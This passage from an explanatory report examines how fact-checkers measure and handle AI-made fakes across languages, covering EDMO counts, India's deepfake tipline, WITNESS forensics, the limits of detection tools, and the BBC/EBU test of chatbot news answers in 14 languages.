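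The figures also combine all languages. Six of the 32 contributors in June were Spanish and one was Estonian, so an AI-made fake in Estonian enters the count only if that newsroom or a large outlet such as AFP checks it. A fake that no contributor has time to check isn't counted.

### Beyond the EU

EDMO began covering more of Europe in July 2026, with contributors in countries such as Ukraine, Turkey and Georgia. It describes the main false stories in those countries but doesn't publish the share that involve AI.

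ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) gives rougher figures for the whole world. ImageWhisperer, a site that helps people verify images, looked at 3,876 claims that fact-checkers had examined between 1 January and 1 June 2026, and 1,229 of them (32%) involved AI. That is about twice EDMO's June figure, but the two can't be compared directly. EDMO asks organisations to count everything they published, while ImageWhisperer uses a sample, which may contain more AI-made images because the site deals with suspicious images.

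The sample is also unstable. ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) found AI in 94 of 379 claims (25%) in May. The previous period had 867 claims, about 34% of which involved AI, judging by the report's percentages. EDMO's share fell in May too, which makes a real dip more likely, but a sample that shrinks by more than half in a month is weak evidence of a trend. ImageWhisperer's headline figures don't separate Africa, Latin America and Asia.

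Fact-checkers in those regions do report the problem. *Year in review* from Alt News, one of India's best-known fact-checking sites, calls 2025 the year Indian outlets finally had to confront AI-made fakes. About half of the fact-checkers in the worldwide survey called synthetic media a major challenge. Neither source gives a monthly count of fakes.

EDMO's method would be easy to copy. LatamChequea, for example, could send its Latin American members the same short questionnaire. As in Europe, it would measure the share of published work that concerns AI and would miss fakes that nobody checks.

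### India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit

A tipline records what people want checked, including items that never become articles. In India, the Deepfakes Analysis Unit has run one for suspected AI fakes since 25 March 2024. The unit is part of the Misinformation Combat Alliance, which includes many of the country's fact-checkers. Anyone can forward an audio note or video to its WhatsApp number and ask whether AI made or altered it. Meta's *MCA's WhatsApp Helpline* (2024) describes the helpline as a joint launch by the Alliance and Meta, which owns WhatsApp. It is unclear how much of the unit's budget comes from Meta.

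If the fake video of the politician's confession reached a voter in Chennai, she could forward it to the unit on WhatsApp. Staff would examine it with help from partners such as fact-checking organisations, companies and digital laboratories, according to DT Next's *MCA, Meta partner to launch WhatsApp tipline to detect deepfakes in India*. She would then get an assessment, and the unit could warn others through its WhatsApp channel. Small newsrooms also benefit, because few could afford their own audio specialist.

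Like China's labels, the unit's assessments mainly cover how a clip was made, so someone else still has to check whether its caption is true.

The tipline started in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu. It left out Bengali and Marathi, which each have more than 80 million speakers, but it included Tamil, for which researchers couldn't identify any outsourcing firm that moderates posts.

*MCA's WhatsApp tipline trusted to combat AI-generated misinformation*, published by Indian Television, reports that the unit received only hundreds of messages at first. India has hundreds of millions of WhatsApp users, so the low number is better evidence of how many people knew of the tipline than of how many fakes they saw. Some of the messages were probably copies of the same clip, and some clips will have been genuine.

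The load depends heavily on how long each case takes. If the unit received 300 different clips and each took half an hour, one person could deal with all of them in about four weeks. At eight hours each, the same person would need more than a year. The unit's turnaround time and number of analysts aren't known, so the load can't be worked out even for the one desk that sees the demand directly.

The World Economic Forum (2024) presented the unit as a lesson for other countries after India's 2024 general election, and fact-checkers gave it a prize for innovative collaboration at their annual conference that year. It is unclear how busy the unit is in late 2026. If it published how many messages and different clips it receives, in which languages, and how many hours each answer takes, outsiders could see for the first time whether a checking desk was keeping up with the requests it gets.

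### WITNESS and the cases that tools can't solve

Fact-checkers elsewhere can ask for help with the hardest clips. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that trains people to use video as evidence, launched its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in March 2023. It connects journalists, fact-checkers and human rights defenders with media forensics experts, who analyse suspicious files and report back. WITNESS set it up because its partners around the world kept saying they lacked timely and reliable detection tools, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Real World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media*. WITNESS calls this the "detection equity gap".

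The Force adds expertise but few working hours. It takes cases from people who already work on them, so a voter who receives a fake can't send it in herself, whereas voters in India could. For Brazil's October 2026 elections, WITNESS started its first regional force, which brought together Brazilian fact-checkers and forensic experts (WITNESS, *News and Events*). Local experts can hear that an accent is wrong for a politician from Bahia, which a specialist in another country could easily miss.

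WITNESS reports that some of the most advanced detection tools gave no reliable result in 36% of the cases the Force analysed. The reasons included heavy compression and training data that didn't represent the material. Tools are likely to do better on ordinary fakes, because people probably send the Force clips that simpler methods couldn't settle. But the hard cases take up most of a checker's time. The 36% figure doesn't show how many of the failures were due to language.

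### Why compression and language confuse a detector

A detection tool learns from many recordings that people have labelled as real or fake. It looks for small differences, such as unnatural skin texture or an odd pattern in the high frequencies of a voice. Messaging apps compress files before sending them, which removes fine detail, and a clip may be compressed several times as people forward it. Compression may erase the traces of AI, and it can also make a genuine recording look or sound artificial.

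Tools that detect synthetic speech may also fail if nearly all the voices in their training data speak English. Such a tool has few examples of how a real Telugu speaker sounds on a cheap phone, so it may label a real recording as synthetic, or miss a fake whose flaws never appeared in the English examples.

In June 2025 a clip spread in which the actor Shah Rukh Khan seemed to promote a "passive income" app on a television news programme. Factly, a fact-checking group in Hyderabad, ran the three-minute video through several detection tools. *Inside India's Attempt to Tame Deepfakes* (Shaikh, 2025) describes the case and concludes that today's tools are not consistent across languages. It doesn't give error rates for each language, which fact-checkers would need to decide how far to trust a result in Hindi or Tamil.

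Small differences in accuracy matter a lot when most clips are real. In the invented example below, a desk receives 1,000 clips, 150 of them AI-made.

| | Tool on English speech | Same tool on another language |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fakes it catches | 90% | 70% |
| Share of real clips it flags by mistake | 10% | 20% |
| Fakes flagged | 135 | 105 |
| Real clips flagged | 85 | 170 |
| Chance that a flagged clip is fake | 61% | 38% |
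| Fakes missed | 15 | 45 |

In English, the tool flags 220 of the 1,000 clips, and most of those are fake. In the other language it flags 275, most of them real, and misses three times as many fakes. The desk has more clips to check by hand and less reason to trust the ones the tool didn't flag. A wrong flag can also help a politician who really did confess, because he can cite the tool's result to claim the recording is fake.

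New generators make the comparison harder to keep up to date. Tech Policy Press' *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (2025), which draws on the Force's cases, reports that detection is not keeping up with long, highly realistic videos made with a chain of several tools. A test on last year's fakes may therefore overstate how well a detector works now, in English as well as in other languages.

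### The time AI can save

Most fact-checkers already use AI to search for information and to translate, but surveys measure how many use it, not how much time it saves. The ratio shows how much time AI would have to save.

A check might take eight hours: one to choose the claim, three to search for the original and for earlier checks, two to reach the people involved and two to write. If AI cut the search and the writing to one hour each but didn't shorten the time needed to reach people, the check would take five hours, and the same team could handle 60% more claims. But if cheap AI tools also doubled the number of claims that needed a check, the team's workload would still rise by a quarter. If the team had also lost one of its five checkers, the workload for each remaining checker would rise by 56%.

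AI probably saves the least time in the languages with the fewest checkers. More than a third of the organisations in the international survey named poor support for languages other than English as an obstacle. A checker who has to correct a bad translation of a Quechua video may save no time at all. Language models have improved greatly since 2025, which may have changed this. A simple trial could test it by having checkers in several languages do some checks with AI and some without.

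Fact-checkers also save time by sharing work. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* found that 58.4% of organisations worked with partners at least once a month in 2025, up from 35.3% in 2024. Sharing helps most with fakes that cross borders, since a check of a local fake, such as one about a mayor, isn't useful elsewhere. EDMO's June report lists AI images that checkers in Denmark, Spain and Italy examined, and each of those findings could save a newsroom in another country most of the work.

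### Journalists grade AI answers in 14 languages

Many people now ask a chatbot about the news instead of looking for a fact check. In *Digital News Report 2026*, the Reuters Institute found that 10% of respondents used AI chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier. The broadest independent test of chatbots' news answers in several languages is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. It covers 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages.

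The team chose 30 questions that audiences had searched for, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Eighteen broadcasters translated them into their own language. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster put the questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists graded the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They assessed accuracy, sources, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had attributed opinions to the broadcaster that it had not expressed. Project teams reviewed every serious problem the graders had found.

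Of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions, 45% had at least one significant problem, though the rate varied widely between assistants. The accuracy column here covers factual errors but not misquotations.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem | Significant factual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
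| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini had the worst overall result but the fewest factual errors. Its answers often lacked usable links, or they named sources that didn't support them, which made Gemini the least useful for readers who want to verify an answer. Without Gemini, the share of answers with a significant problem falls from 45% to about 34%. Factual errors affected roughly one answer in six, and they matter more than sourcing problems to readers who only want to know whether an answer is true.

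The team picked questions on which most of the broadcasters had published something, and didn't try to trick the assistants. Assistants may do worse on a local rumour that no newsroom has covered. Many broadcasters normally block AI assistants from their sites but lifted the blocks for the test, so ordinary users may get answers based on poorer material. But in every question the team also asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's sources where possible, which gave it more chances to misquote them.

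The 45% is a poor guide to what a chatbot gets wrong in late 2026, because the companies have since replaced the models tested, including GPT-4o in ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The BBC's own results had already improved between its first study and this one, from 51% of answers with a significant problem to 37%. Some of that gain may come from the questions, which included fewer fast-moving stories because the team had to fix them further in advance.

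### Were the answers worse in smaller languages?

The full title of the EBU's press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) gives the rate as 45% "regardless of language or territory". The study found serious errors in every language it tested, but it doesn't show that the error rate was the same in all of them.

The study had 23 sets of answers, one for each broadcaster except Finland's, which had two because it tested both Finnish and Swedish. The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67% across the sets, and the share with a serious accuracy problem from 8% to 40%. Each set had only about 120 answers, so chance alone could move a result by around nine points either way, but that is too little to explain the gap between 26% and 67%. Different journalists also graded each set, and stricter graders would report more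 problems. The team warns that it didn't design the study to compare languages.

Answers in English were significantly more likely to include at least one direct source. This result doesn't depend on how strict the graders were, because a program can count links. Georgia's public broadcaster noticed that most answers relied on English-language summaries even when its journalists asked for Georgian sources, so Georgian readers may have to check those answers in a second language.

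A fairer comparison would have bilingual journalists grade answers to the same question in two languages, to separate differences in the quality of the answers from differences in how strictly journalists grade. The test would also need to cover more languages. No broadcaster from Africa, Latin America or south or east Asia took part, so it has no results for Hindi, Arabic, Kiswahili or Indonesian. Journalists in Portugal and Spain graded the Portuguese and Spanish answers, so we can infer little from their grades about how well a chatbot answers a question about Bolivian politics, for example.

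Chatbots make mistakes in English too. In August 2026 Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online. Multiple models repeated the misinformation, both before and after Full Fact had written about it, so publishing a fact check doesn't ensure that a chatbot will use it. Chatbots can find even fewer fact checks in languages with one fact-checking outlet or none.

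### Who paid for the graders

The graders were 271 journalists employed by the broadcasters, which presumably paid for their time. Much of the broadcasters' money comes from licence fees or taxes, so in effect the public paid to test the products of four technology companies. One advantage is that the graders were independent of those companies, unlike the raters Google pays through its contractors.

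The test probably took a modest amount of work. The journalists graded 3,062 answers, or about 11 each, including answers to extra questions on local topics. If each answer took 15 minutes, each journalist spent roughly three hours grading. Preparing the questions, briefing the graders and reviewing their work would add to this, and the team calls the research intensive and time-consuming. Still, many newsrooms could run a test like this if someone coordinated it.

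The EBU and its members wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. But the EBU still cited the October 2025 results when it called for stricter rules on AI companies in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). This suggests it had no newer results.

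Growth in chatbot use can cancel out improvements in the quality of answers. The share of answers that the BBC found flawed fell by 27% between its two studies. The share of people who get news from chatbots then rose by 43% in a year. If both trends continued at these rates, the number of flawed answers that people read would stay about the same (0.73 × 1.43 = 1.04). This is a rough estimate, because the number of users doesn't show how many questions each of them asks.

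### Which languages are falling behind

Showing that a gap is widening takes at least two measurements, and most languages don't have them. The EU requires platforms to publish counts of their moderators, which help because they are the only figures broken down by language.

| Languages | Measurements over time | Direction of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| German, Danish | TikTok's moderators fell between 2023 and 2024 while its EU audience grew | Probably widening |
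| Latvian, Estonian | TikTok added moderators, Meta cut its tiny teams | Unclear |
| EU languages together | EDMO's contributors published fewer fact checks, with AI-made fakes a larger share | Probably widening slowly |
| Hindi, Tamil, Telugu | One early count of messages to the Deepfakes Analysis Unit | Unknown |
| Georgian, Ukrainian | One test of AI answers | Unknown |
| Kiswahili, Quechua, Guarani, Maghrebi Arabic | None in EDMO's counts, the EBU test or the Indian tipline | Unknown |

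Even the first row is uncertain. Software makes most of TikTok's removals, so the company may need fewer German speakers than before. Their number has fallen relative to the audience, but without error rates by language, we can't tell whether more harmful German videos stay online. The EDMO figures are also weak evidence of a trend, because they cover only two months and the contributors differed between them.

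German and Danish appear at the top because EU law makes platforms count their staff, and no such rule covers the languages at the bottom. The ranking therefore doesn't show that the problem is worst in German and Danish. Interviews with moderators and users in 2024 and 2025 pointed to poor checking in several of the languages at the bottom, but a single round of interviews can't show whether it has since got worse. To find out, a fact-checking group in Nairobi or Lima would need to record each month how many suspicious clips people send it in each language and how many it answers.
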